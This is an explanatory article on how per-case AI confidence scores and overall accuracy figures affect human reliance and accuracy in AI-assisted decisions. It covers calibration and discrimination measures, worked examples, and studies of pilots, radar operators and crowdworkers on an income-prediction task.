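# Per-case confidence scores and overall accuracy figures in AI-assisted decisions

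## What the two kinds of performance information tell a decision maker

An AI decision aid is a program that recommends an answer to a person who makes the final decision. A doctor may read a scan with a suggested diagnosis beside it, or a judge may see a prediction about a defendant before ruling on bail. Both the program and the person make mistakes. Ideally, the person catches some of the program's errors and accepts its help elsewhere. To do this, the person needs some idea of when the program is likely to be right. Designers can provide the AI's overall accuracy, a confidence score for each case, or both.

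A user can learn an AI's overall accuracy in two ways. *Stated accuracy* is the share of cases the AI got right in earlier testing, as reported to the user (for example, "this system is right 75% of the time"). *Observed accuracy* is the share it got right during the user's own work with it, which the user can know only by learning the correct answers afterwards. The two figures often differ, because the user's cases may be harder than the test cases and because accuracy over a small number of cases varies by chance. If an AI's true accuracy is 75%, its observed accuracy over 20 cases will fall between 65% and 85% only about four times in five.

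*Per-case confidence* is the AI's displayed estimate of the chance that its answer on this one case is correct. An overall accuracy figure does not give a separate estimate for each case. High accuracy figures may lead people to accept more of an AI's advice, but they may not help people tell which cases to trust, as Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) point out in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. The user is trying to achieve *selective reliance*, which means following the AI only on cases where it is more likely to be right than the user is.

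### Where a confidence score comes from

Most of the research concerns classifiers, programs that assign each case to one of a fixed set of categories. Many of them produce confidence as a by-product. A neural network, for example, computes a raw number for every category, and a formula called the softmax then turns these numbers into positive fractions that sum to 1:

$$\text{softmax}(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

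Here $z_k$ is the raw number for category $k$. If two categories have raw numbers of 2 and 0, their fractions are 0.88 and 0.12. The network outputs the category with the larger fraction, and the interface can display "88% confident".

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) lists other ways to get a confidence score. Logistic regression and naive Bayes, two older statistical methods, also yield category probabilities directly. Developers can run several versions of a model, called an ensemble, and estimate confidence from how much the versions vary. For large language models, which write free text, the paper describes confidence estimation as an open research area. Candidate methods use the likelihood the model assigns to each piece of text in its answer, or compare several of its answers to the same question.

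This arithmetic does not guarantee that an answer marked 88% has an 88% chance of being right. The fractions sum to 1 whether or not they match how often the answers are right, so developers have to check them against data.

### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and frequency: of the cases marked 80%, 80% are correct. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used as their main measure. To compute it, an analyst sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, say ten bins each ten percentage points wide. In each bin the analyst takes the share of correct answers and the average displayed confidence, and notes the gap between them. The ECE is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of predictions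 in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

The formula takes absolute gaps, so it does not show whether the scores are too high or too low. *Overconfidence* means that average displayed confidence is above the AI's actual accuracy, and *underconfidence* means that it is below. Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of their day were overconfident, unlike the smaller networks of a decade earlier. But *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some newer families of image classifiers are both highly accurate and well calibrated.

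*Discrimination* is the degree to which confidence is higher on the AI's correct answers than on its wrong ones. Li and Steyvers call it metacognitive sensitivity, and forecasters call it resolution. One common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 1 when the scores separate correct answers from wrong ones perfectly and 0.5 when they don't separate them at all. Scores with an AUC of 0.5 are *uninformative confidence*.

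Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated yet have no discrimination. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time and displays 75% on every case. Its ECE is 0 because 75% of the cases marked 75% are correct, but its AUC is 0.5, and the display adds nothing to a statement of overall accuracy. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, notes more generally that a predictor that ignores the case and always returns the base rate satisfies the definition of calibration. Similarly, a weather forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is calibrated, but *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes that more refined forecasts would let people fit their decisions to their own needs.

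Suppose another AI is also right 75% of the time overall, but it displays 95% on half of the cases and 55% on the other half, and is right at exactly those rates. Its ECE is also 0, but 63% of its correct answers carry the higher score, compared with 10% of its wrong ones, and its AUC is 0.77. The two AIs also differ in the average squared gap between score and outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) splits this error into the variance of the outcome, minus the variance that the scores explain, plus a term for lack of calibration. The constant score of 75% explains none of the variance, so its error is 0.1875. The scores of 95% and 55% explain some of it, which lowers the error to 0.1475.

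The distinction between calibration and discrimination also matters to developers. According to Li and Steyvers, developers can often improve calibration after training by rescaling the scores, but improving discrimination typically requires changing the model or its training.

### A worked example

The example of the AI with scores of 95% and 55% shows what each kind of information is worth. The AI is right on 95% of the cases in one half, its strong half, and on 55% in the other, its weak half. Each question has two possible answers. The person is right on 65% of the cases in each half, and the person's errors are independent of the AI's. The person can tell which half a case belongs to only from the score.

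The person follows the AI whenever the displayed figure exceeds 65%, and otherwise keeps their own answer. This is the sensible rule for someone who takes the figures at face value. Li and Steyvers derive its general form, in which a person who wants to be right as often as possible should follow the AI only when its confidence is above a switch-point, the confidence level at which the AI and the person are equally likely to be right.

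The measure that matters is *assisted accuracy*, the share of final answers the person gets right after seeing the AI's information. With the overall figure alone, the person sees 75% on every case, always follows the AI, and is right 75% of the time, up from 65% unaided. With calibrated scores, the person follows the AI on its strong half (95% correct) and decides alone on its weak half (65% correct), for an average of 80%. In this example, the overall figure adds ten points and good per-case confidence adds another five.

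The next step is to distort the scores while leaving the AI's answers, and the person's rule, as they were.

| Display | Strong half | Weak half | ECE (points) | AUC | Assisted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall figure only | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.50 | 75% |
| Calibrated scores | 95% | 55% | 0 | 0.77 | 80% |
| Overconfident scores | 99% | 75% | 12 | 0.77 | 75% |
| Underconfident scores | 64% | 51% | 17.5 | 0.77 | 65% |
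| Random scores | 95% or 55% | 95% or 55% | 20 | 0.50 | 70% |
| Swapped scores | 55% | 95% | 40 | 0.23 | 60% |

With the overconfident scores, every case is above the 65% threshold, so the person always follows the AI and gains nothing from the per-case information. With the underconfident scores, no case is above it, so the person works alone at 65% accuracy. With random scores, the person follows the AI on an arbitrary half of the cases, where it is right 75% of the time, and uses their own judgement on the rest, which gives 70%. Swapped scores are the most harmful, since the person overrides the AI where it is excellent and follows it where it is barely better than a coin toss. The resulting 60% is lower than the person achieves without AI. Three of the four distorted displays therefore leave the person worse off than a plain accuracy figure would, and the overconfident one leaves them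 no better off.

The ECE does not reliably show the size of this harm. Random scores have a higher ECE than the underconfident ones but reduce accuracy less. A distortion changes the person's decision only if it moves a score across their own switch-point. If the overconfident scores had been 97% and 60%, the person would still have made the same choices as before and reached 80% accuracy.

Some distortions are also easier to undo than others. The overconfident and underconfident scores still rank the strong half above the weak half, and they have the same AUC as the calibrated scores. A person who knew of the bias could recover the full benefit by moving the threshold to 80% for the overconfident scores or 60% for the underconfident ones. A person who knew that the scores were swapped could reverse the rule. No rule helps with random scores, because they don't distinguish the strong half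 from the weak half.

Showing stated accuracy beside the scores would help with part of this. The overconfident scores average 87% and the underconfident ones 57.5%, so a user who knows that the AI is right 75% of the time has reason to suspect them. But the random and the swapped scores both average exactly 75%. They are neither overconfident nor underconfident by the definition above, so users could not detect them by comparing their average with stated accuracy, only through experience with the correct answers. People may not reason this way, and may not notice even an obvious bias, which is why the experiments in the following sections are necessary.

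### When the person and the AI fail on the same cases

The example so far assumes that the person is equally good on both halves. This favors the confidence scores, since cases that are hard for a program are often hard for people too. Suppose instead that the person is right on 80% of the AI's strong half and 50% of its weak half, which leaves their average at 65%. The AI is now more accurate on both halves, by 95% to 80% and by 55% to 50%. Even with the AI's scores, the person does best by following it everywhere, which makes them right 75% of the time. The overall accuracy figure alone already leads them to do this, so calibrated scores don't improve their decisions here.

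Confidence scores can even lower accuracy. If the person keeps the 65% threshold, which is based on their average accuracy, they will override the AI on its weaker half of cases and be right on only 50% of them. Assisted accuracy then drops to 72.5%, even with faultless scores. To avoid this, the person would have to know how accurate they are on the hard cases, which the AI's confidence doesn't tell them.

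The result is much better when the pattern is reversed. A person who is right on 50% of the AI's strong half and 80% of its weak half also averages 65%, but reaches 87.5% with the same AI and the same scores. A display with the same calibration and discrimination can therefore add nothing, 5 points or 12.5 points to accuracy, depending on where the person makes mistakes.

*Error overlap* is the extent to which a person and an AI fail on the same cases. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures it as the covariance of their errors, which is how much more often they fail together than they would if their errors were unrelated. If their error rates are 35% and 25% and their errors are unrelated, both fail on 8.75% of cases. The person who struggles with the same cases as the AI fails together with it on 11.75%, and the person with the opposite profile on 5.75%.

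Overriding the AI can affect accuracy in two kinds of case, which the same paper calls the opportunity (the AI is wrong and the human right) and the risk (the AI is right and the human wrong). In the original example, a person who decides alone on the weak half gains 14.6 points of accuracy from the opportunity and loses 9.6 to the risk, for a net gain of five. When the errors overlap, the same policy gains 11.3 points and loses 13.8, for a net loss of 2.5. Some cases are still worth overriding, but a low AI score no longer identifies them well enough for the policy to improve accuracy.

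Several theoretical papers arrive at the same condition. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that when the AI's errors correlate negatively with the human's, the decision maker can construct strategies that guarantee an improvement. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, derive a threshold for the correlation, above which no rule that combines the two answers and their confidence scores can beat the better of the two judges. Their formula is an approximation for two equally good judges who do little better than chance, and it works poorly outside those conditions. In the overlapping example, the correlation is only about 0.15 and the formula gives a threshold above 1, which no correlation can reach, so a gain should be possible. But the AI's scores yield no gain, because the AI is the better judge at every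 score it displays. A low overall correlation therefore does not guarantee a benefit. The person has to do better than the AI on some recognisable group of cases.

Some evidence suggests that people and machines differ in useful ways. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) compares how people and neural networks classified 4,800 images. It estimates a correlation of around 0.4 between the judgements of a human and a machine, against around 0.7 for two humans and 0.65 to 0.75 for two machines. However, a statistical model combined the judgements, so the result concerns what a combination could achieve, not what people do when they see a confidence score. The images were also artificially noisy, and other tasks may show more or less overlap.

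### Measures of reliance

Assisted accuracy shows whether the person ended up right, but not how they used the AI. Two simpler measures are common. The *agreement rate* is the share of all cases in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. The *switch rate* covers only cases where the person and the AI first disagreed, and is the share of those in which the person adopted the AI's answer. Zhang and colleagues regard the switch rate as the stricter measure of trust, because the agreement rate also includes cases where the two agreed from the start. For numerical answers, such as a price estimate, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes an equivalent called weight of advice, the degree to which people shift their estimate towards the AI's.

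Neither rate takes account of whether the AI was right, but other measures do. *Over-reliance* is accepting wrong AI advice, which some papers call misuse or automation bias. *Under-reliance* is rejecting right AI advice, also called disuse or conservatism bias. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two finer measures that use only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, among those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the person kept their answer, among those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

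Applied to the original worked example, with a person who is right on 65% of both halves, the measures come out as follows (rounded).

| Display | Agreement rate | Switch rate | RAIR | RSR | Assisted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall figure only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Calibrated scores | 76% | 43% | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Overconfident scores | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
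| Underconfident scores | 58% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 65% |
| Random scores | 79% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Swapped scores | 82% | 57% | 37% | 10% | 60% |

The swapped scores produce a higher switch rate than the calibrated ones (57% against 43%) and a higher agreement rate, but assisted accuracy is 20 points lower. A researcher who saw only the switch rates might correctly conclude that the swapped scores had built more trust, but that trust is misplaced. A higher switch rate is therefore not evidence of selective reliance. Switching more often when the score is high is not sufficient evidence either, since the person in the example does this with the swapped scores. It shows that people respond to the score, but whether this helps them depends on how well the score indicates that the AI is right.

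RAIR and RSR have to be read together because switching to the AI's answer arbitrarily always gives two figures that sum to 100%. Someone who adopts the AI's answer in an arbitrary 70% of disagreements, for example, will have a RAIR of 70% and an RSR of 30%. A sum above 100%, such as the 153% for calibrated scores, means that people switch to the AI's answer at a higher rate when it is right than when it is wrong.

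Studies commonly report rates that don't account for correctness. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies, selected because each included at least one objective measure of appropriate reliance. Eight of these also reported agreement rates and eight reported switch rates. Raees and Papangelis note that neither rate captures whether reliance was appropriate. Thirteen of the studies measured over-reliance and ten measured RAIR.

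Researchers can overstate over-reliance when they compute it from final answers alone, because they also count mistakes the person had made before seeing the AI's advice. In the example with calibrated scores, the person ends up with the AI's wrong answer on 41.5% of the cases where the AI errs. That figure includes 35% where the person had already made the same mistake, and only 6.5% where they gave up a correct answer after seeing the advice.

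Even those 6.5% are not mistakes in any useful sense, because they lie in the strong half, where the AI is right 95% of the time and following it is the correct policy. For this reason, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to definitions that judge reliance by how each case turned out. They propose comparing the person with an ideal decision maker who has the same information. They split the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases, given how often the person follows it.

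If a decision maker knows only which half a case belongs to, the best possible result in the example is the 80% that calibrated scores produce. Overconfident scores lose five points and underconfident scores lose 15, all of it reliance loss. Swapped scores lose 20 points. About one of these comes from switching in 57% of disagreements when 43% would have been best, and the other 19 are discrimination loss, which comes from switching in the wrong cases. Random scores lose ten points, nine of them through discrimination loss.

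All measures based on initial disagreement require the person to answer before seeing the AI's advice. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used this order. Many real decision aids show the advice from the start. In those cases, a researcher can still compute agreement and assisted accuracy, but cannot directly tell which answers the AI changed.

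## Pilots told overall reliability or given updated confidence

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) is an early direct comparison of overall accuracy with per-case confidence. Instructor pilots in a flight simulator used a decision aid that diagnosed icing. Unlike in most later experiments, a wrong decision could stall the aircraft, and the pilots could change their minds after acting.

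### The icing problem

According to Dow (2005), turboprop pilots who encounter ice usually need to do little more than switch on the ice protection and find an altitude free of ice, but some encounters have ended in stalls and loss of control.

The correct response to a stall caused by ice depends on whether the ice is on the wing or the tail. Ice on the wing disturbs the airflow, so the wing loses lift at a smaller angle to the oncoming air than usual. The pilot then has to lower the nose and add power. The horizontal tail normally pushes down to keep the nose up, so if ice makes the tail stall, the nose drops. The pilot then has to pull back on the controls and usually retract the flaps, because extended flaps increase the load on the tail. Each remedy makes the other kind of stall worse. The tail is more likely to stall on a landing approach, when the flaps are extended and there is little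 height for correcting a mistake.

*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), which Sarter co-wrote, describes the research program that the aid came from. Conventional sensors detect ice but not its effect on how the aircraft flies. The program instead treated the whole aircraft as the sensor and explored using neural networks to estimate this effect from flight data. Such a system can be wrong for reasons a pilot can't see. In simulations, for example, long waves in the air, with crests 8 to 24 kilometers apart, could reduce performance in much the same way as ice.

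In an earlier experiment, reported in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches each. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display (which reports the icing condition) and nine had a command display (which tells the pilot what to do). Accurate information from either display improved the pilots' handling of the ice. With inaccurate information, they did worse than the pilots who had no aid, especially with the command display. The pilots therefore needed a way to tell good advice from bad, which neither display was designed to provide.

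### The two groups

McGuirl and Sarter compared two groups of 15 instructor pilots. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a simulator on a moving platform. The fixed group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the updated group saw the aid's confidence change during the flight. Their display showed the current confidence level and its recent trend.

Spain's (2009) dissertation, *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, reviews the experiment and gives the accuracy and confidence levels. The aid in the fixed condition was 70% accurate, equivalent to wrong advice on eight or nine of 28 approaches. In the updated condition, confidence varied between 89%, 50% and 25%. The designers used as their model the likelihood alarm display of Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), which replaces a single alarm with graded ones for more and less probable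 events. In that study, people who monitored alarms while doing a tracking task performed better with graded alarms than with an on-off alarm.

The updated group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work. Spain reports that when the aid's advice was wrong, the fixed group tended to follow it too often, while the updated group's compliance was more appropriate.

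The updated group also estimated the aid's accuracy better, even though the fixed group had received an overall figure before they flew. The fixed group may have revised that figure because of a few memorable successes or failures. After only 28 approaches, the revised figure could easily be further from the truth than the stated one. The updated group received repeated reminders that the aid's reliability varied.

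McGuirl and Sarter conclude that the updated display improved trust calibration, meaning the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Spain objects that they inferred trust from compliance. Trust is an attitude, and a pilot may follow an aid they distrust because they have no time to do anything else. This objection weakens the claim about trust but does not affect the finding about stalls.

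A more serious limit is that only 30 pilots flew the two groups' 840 approaches, so a few unusually skilled pilots in one group could have affected the comparison. Instructor pilots also know a lot about stalls and can check a diagnosis against the feel of the aircraft. People with less expertise may gain less from a warning that the aid is unsure, because they have less knowledge of their own to rely on.

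### Case-level information or a prompt to look again

Unlike the fixed group's display, the updated group's display showed pilots how far to trust the aid on the current approach. It also kept changing, which may have drawn their attention back to a decision they had already made. Either difference could have reduced the number of stalls.

Both explanations fit the pilots' greater willingness to reverse a first response. A pilot who sees a score of 50% may treat the diagnosis as tentative from the start and abandon it when the aircraft responds badly. Or the pilot may notice that the display has changed, check the airspeed and pitch again, and discover the mistake that way. In the second case, a light that flashed every few seconds might have had some of the same effect.

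Confidence scores could improve a pilot's diagnoses even without other evidence. Suppose the scores are calibrated, the ice is always on either the wing or the tail, and the aid names one of them. A pilot with no other evidence should follow the aid when the score is 89%. When the score is 25%, the pilot should choose the other diagnosis, which is 75% likely to be right. That raises the chance of being right by 50 percentage points compared with following the aid. If one approach in ten had a score of 25%, the pilot's overall accuracy would rise by five points. At 50%, both diagnoses are equally likely, so the score is useful only if it leads the pilot to look for other evidence.

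The two explanations therefore overlap, because a middling confidence score is partly meant to prompt a second look. The case-level information accounts for the benefit if prompts help more when the aid is likely to be wrong, but not if prompts at arbitrary moments help just as much.

Two more groups could have separated these possibilities. One would see a fixed confidence score from the start of each approach. The other would see a display that changed just as often as the updated confidence display but was unrelated to whether the aid was correct. Adding a group that saw confidence but never learned the overall figure, alongside one that had both, would show whether each kind of information makes the other more useful. The income-prediction experiment by Zhang and colleagues also compares confidence with accuracy information alone, in a task without continuous updating.

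### A confidence score that does not change

*The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) provides part of the missing evidence. Forty-one students looked at simulated radar images for one second each and decided whether an enemy target was present. After the image disappeared, an aid gave its advice with a single confidence score of 75%, 50% or 25%, which stayed the same until the student answered. For a quarter of the images, students had no aid. Each student judged 192 images, half high quality and half low, and learned after each answer whether it was correct.

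The aid never missed a target but often raised false alarms, so the score can be read as the chance that a target was there. The score was calibrated by design, with targets present in 75%, 50% and 25% of the images at the three levels. The table gives the results for the high-quality images, with accuracy figures calculated from the published averages. The last column shows the accuracy someone would achieve by ignoring the image, answering "target" at 75% and "no target" at 25%, and guessing at 50%.

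| Confidence score | Students reported a target | False alarm rate | Students' accuracy | Accuracy from the score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 77% | 63% | 70% | 75% |
| 50% | 52% | 40% | 62% | 50% |
| 25% | 34% | 26% | 70% | 75% |

The students responded to the scores even though nothing on the screen was updating, so case-level information is enough to change how often people follow an aid. This makes it more plausible that the pilots responded to what their display showed and not just to the fact that it changed. The evidence is not conclusive, because the students could not reverse an action and see what happened, and reversals were a large part of the pilots' result.

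The false alarm rate rose from 36% without the aid to 63% at the highest score. Spain and Bliss regard this rise as a drawback of showing confidence, and liken it to automation bias. But using the score well would also produce some rise. When three images in four contain a target, a person should say "target" on weaker evidence, which leads to more false alarms. The false alarm rate alone can't show whether the students relied on the aid too much.

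The accuracy columns show a different problem. At scores of 75% and 25%, the students were less accurate than if they had followed the score alone, even though they had also seen the image. They roughly matched their answers to the score, reporting a target on about three quarters of the images marked 75%, when they would have been right more often by reporting one nearly every time. They also gave the low scores too little weight. With low-quality images and a score of 25%, they were right only a little more than half the time, when always answering "no target" would have been right 75% of the time.

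Spain found a similar weakness in the dissertation, which used the same kind of task with 115 participants. He suggests that people used the score to judge how good the aid was, much as they might judge a hesitant adviser, when they could have used it to estimate how likely a target was. A score of 25% means there is probably no target, which is already a good answer, but a person who takes it to mean that the aid is not much help falls back on a blurred image. The pilots could also read their display either way whenever it fell to 25%.

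The students' responses also depended on what they had been told about the aid. Spain and Bliss described the same aid, with the same scores, to some students as an advanced system with superior test results and to others as an obsolete one. When the images were low quality and the score was 75%, students who were told the aid was advanced reported a target on 85% of the images, compared with 74% for those told it was obsolete. An aid's general reputation can therefore change how people use a case-level score. No group received a numerical accuracy figure without confidence scores, so the experiment can't show which of the two is more useful.

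### Stated reliability in combat identification

Soldiers who use a combat identification system face a related problem. A device on the rifle signals a transponder on the other soldier's helmet, and a reply identifies a friend. If there is no reply, the other soldier may be an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed. How readily a soldier should treat the lack of a reply as a sign of an enemy depends on how reliable the system is.

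Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust in and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, had 24 people work with a simulated system at different levels of reliability and told half of them the level. They measured reliance through response bias, a person's general readiness to call a target hostile. This readiness followed the system's actual reliability more closely among the people who were told the level. Telling people a system's overall reliability can therefore improve their reliance on it when reliability differs between blocks of work.

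Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in *Beyond Identity*, tested different ways of displaying a system's reliability. They showed it as a pie chart or a random mesh pattern, either in the same graphic as the target's identity or separately. People relied on the system more appropriately when the two were combined. They also told friend from enemy better with the mesh than with the pie chart, although in a second experiment with still scenes this advantage appeared only at the lower levels of reliability. A reliability figure seems to be most useful where the person is already looking to read the advice. The icing experiment did not control for this, since one group had its information on a live display and the other had to remember a number.

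## Income prediction with confidence added to accuracy feedback

In Zhang and colleagues' income-prediction experiment, all participants knew how accurate the AI had been, and half also saw a confidence score for each case. The score stayed the same while they decided, unlike the changing display that complicated the icing experiment.

### Accuracy information for everyone, confidence for half

Participants guessed whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight attributes such as age, occupation and years of education. The profiles came from the Adult Income dataset, a public collection of 48,842 records used in many studies of AI advice. People can attempt the task without training, and mistakes have no serious consequences.

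Zhang and colleagues split 72 crowdworkers, people who do small online jobs for pay, into eight groups of nine. The groups differed in whether participants saw the AI's confidence score, whether they saw its prediction, and whether they knew an attribute that the model lacked. Participants gave their own answer first. Those who saw the AI's prediction could then keep their answer or switch. The others had to decide whether to hand the case to the AI without seeing its prediction.

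Each participant judged 40 profiles, eight from each of five confidence bands between 50% and 100%. The interface showed the confidence score as the number of times out of ten that the model would be correct. This wording makes clear that the score is the model's chance of being right, which Spain suspected his participants had not understood.

Zhang and colleagues told every group how accurate the model had been on the last ten training trials and gave them the correct answer after every trial, so all groups were well placed to judge the AI's overall accuracy. The experiment therefore compares accuracy information alone with accuracy information plus calibrated confidence. No group saw confidence scores without accuracy information, so the results can't show whether the scores would have worked as well alone. The feedback may have helped, since it let participants see that predictions with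 high scores were usually right.

### Switching followed the scores

Participants without scores switched to the AI's answer about equally often in all five confidence bands. They knew roughly how accurate the model was overall, but this did not help them identify the cases where it was most likely to be right. Participants with scores switched more often when confidence was above 80%. The interaction between seeing scores and confidence band was statistically significant, F(4,256) = 15.8, p < .001.

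The same pattern appeared among participants who delegated without seeing the AI's prediction, so they must have used the score rather than reacted to the answer itself. This distinction matters because profiles with high scores may simply be easy ones, where the AI's answer looks right as soon as a person sees it.

Each combination of conditions had only nine people, but the main comparison is between 36 people with scores and 36 without, so the small groups are less of a problem for this result. The comparison among those who delegated blind has 18 people on each side. Each person's switch rate is also imprecise, because a participant whose errors are independent of the AI's will disagree with it on only three or four of the eight profiles in a band. The experiment is good evidence that confidence scores affect when people follow an AI, but it gives only a rough idea of how much. The effect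 may also depend on the task, since confidence had no detectable effect on switching in the speed-dating experiment described in the next section.

In a second experiment, nine people saw an explanation of how each attribute had contributed to the prediction. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that this helped people judge when to trust the model, though with so few participants they could have detected only a large effect.

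### Why accuracy did not improve

The confidence scores made participants more selective about switching to the AI's prediction but did not improve assisted accuracy. Participants alone were right on 65% of the profiles and the AI on 75%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to overlap between human and AI errors. They plotted accuracy by confidence band and found that people also did worse on the profiles where the model was less confident. Low scores therefore led participants to rely on their own judgement on the profiles where it was least accurate.

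The experiment's design makes it possible to estimate how much this matters. A calibrated model is right on about 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% of the profiles in the five bands, an average of 75%. The table applies these figures to two hypothetical participants, who are both right on 65% of all profiles. One is right on 65% in every band. The other is right on 50%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 80%, from the lowest band to the highest.

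| When the participant follows the AI | Equally accurate in every band | Less accurate where the AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 65% | 65% |
| In an arbitrary half of disagreements | 70% | 70% |
| Only above 80% confidence | 75% | 71% |
| Only above 60% confidence | 77% | 74% |
| Always | 75% | 75% |

Participants without confidence scores switched at a similar rate in every band, as in the second row. Those with scores moved towards the pattern in the third row. The first hypothetical participant would gain five points from this change, but the second would gain only one and would do best to follow the AI in every band. Error overlap is therefore a plausible explanation.

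The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest gain, so its result suggests only that there was no large improvement. With 36 people in each group and 40 answers from each person, a true improvement of three points would more likely than not have failed to reach statistical significance.

The choice of profiles also affects the result. Zhang and colleagues took equal numbers from each band, which included more uncertain cases than usual, so the model was right on only 75% of the profiles, compared with 84% of its ordinary test data. This gave participants more opportunities to improve on the AI by overriding it. In ordinary use, more cases would have high scores, so always following the AI would work better, and confidence scores would help people with similar skills even less.

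Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, trace the problem to the evidence that the person and the AI each have. They define overlap as the share of the AI's clues that the person already holds. In their mathematical model, a person who weighs all the evidence correctly does at least as well as the better of the two alone, and strictly better unless the AI's evidence already includes everything the person knows. The income task comes close to this exception, because the participants and the AI worked from almost the same few attributes. A person may know something about an occupation that the data don't show, but apparently not enough to correct many of the AI's mistakes.

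Overlap also makes disagreements less useful. In Guo and colleagues' theory of human-AI teams, two judges with correlated errors disagree mostly where neither has strong evidence, so choosing between their answers is close to guessing.

Another way to look for useful differences between people and an AI is to have software choose between their answers, using the AI's answer when its confidence is high and a person's when it is low. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that this kind of rule reached 69.3% accuracy, only 0.4 points more than the AI alone. The AI was about 20 points more accurate than people on average, and its calibrated confidence did not reliably identify the cases where people would do better.

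*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a better result from giving low-confidence cases to people. Accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people also received evidence gathered by an AI assistant, without its reasoning or judgement. People were more accurate than the assistant on those cases. A low confidence score can therefore be a good reason to ask a person, if that person is more accurate on such cases or has additional information.

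### Misjudging one's own accuracy

Error overlap may not fully explain the result. To use a confidence score well, people have to compare it with their own chance of being right, which they may misjudge. Zhang and colleagues' participants were right on 65% of the profiles, but they switched to the AI's prediction more often only when its confidence passed 80%. They may have overestimated their own accuracy, or they may not have found a score of 70% impressive.

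Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, studied self-confidence in three experiments with the same kind of income task. In the first, 94 people judged 20 profiles. For each profile, they gave an answer, rated their confidence in it from 50% to 100%, saw the AI's prediction and then made a final decision. Fifty also saw the AI's confidence. The AI was right on six of ten profiles where its confidence was low (60% on average) and nine of ten where it was high (90% on average).

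Showing the AI's confidence did not significantly change participants' accuracy. Those who saw it accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often, which suggests that the scores made them more cautious overall. The other group saw the predictions with neither confidence scores nor an accuracy figure. Zhang and colleagues made a different comparison but also found no improvement in accuracy.

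Ma and colleagues then looked at the cases where a participant and the AI disagreed. There were only two possible answers, so one of them had to be right. Participants made more wrong final decisions when they had been confident in a wrong answer or unsure of a right one. This would be expected if people keep answers they feel sure of and give up those they doubt, whatever the AI's confidence score.

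People with poorly calibrated self-confidence also showed more over-reliance (a correlation of 0.34) and more under-reliance (0.40). These correlations are harder to interpret because Ma and colleagues computed both measures from final answers alone. Someone who is bad at the task and doesn't know it will have poorly calibrated self-confidence and many wrong final answers, even if they ignore the AI.

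The next experiment tested whether people could learn to judge themselves better. Ma and colleagues divided 241 people, who worked without an AI, into four groups:

- One group had to explain why their answer might be wrong before rating their confidence.
- One group could bet up to ten coins on each answer, with the coins later converted into a bonus.
- One group first practised on 20 profiles, learning after each whether they had been right and whether their confidence had been too high or too low. They also saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy.
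- A control group had no help.

Explaining why an answer might be wrong and practising with feedback both improved calibration compared with the control group, but betting did not. All three methods improved accuracy, perhaps because they made people think harder. The control group had the worst calibration, yet they considered their self-confidence more appropriate than people in the two groups whose calibration improved considered theirs. People who misjudge their own accuracy may therefore see no reason to adjust their confidence.

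In the third experiment, 117 people worked with an AI and saw its confidence on every case. Fifty-seven of them first practised with feedback, as in the second experiment. When they later disagreed with the AI, they followed whichever side was more confident more often than the control group did. They also rejected correct advice less often and had higher final accuracy, but they accepted wrong advice about as often as the control group.

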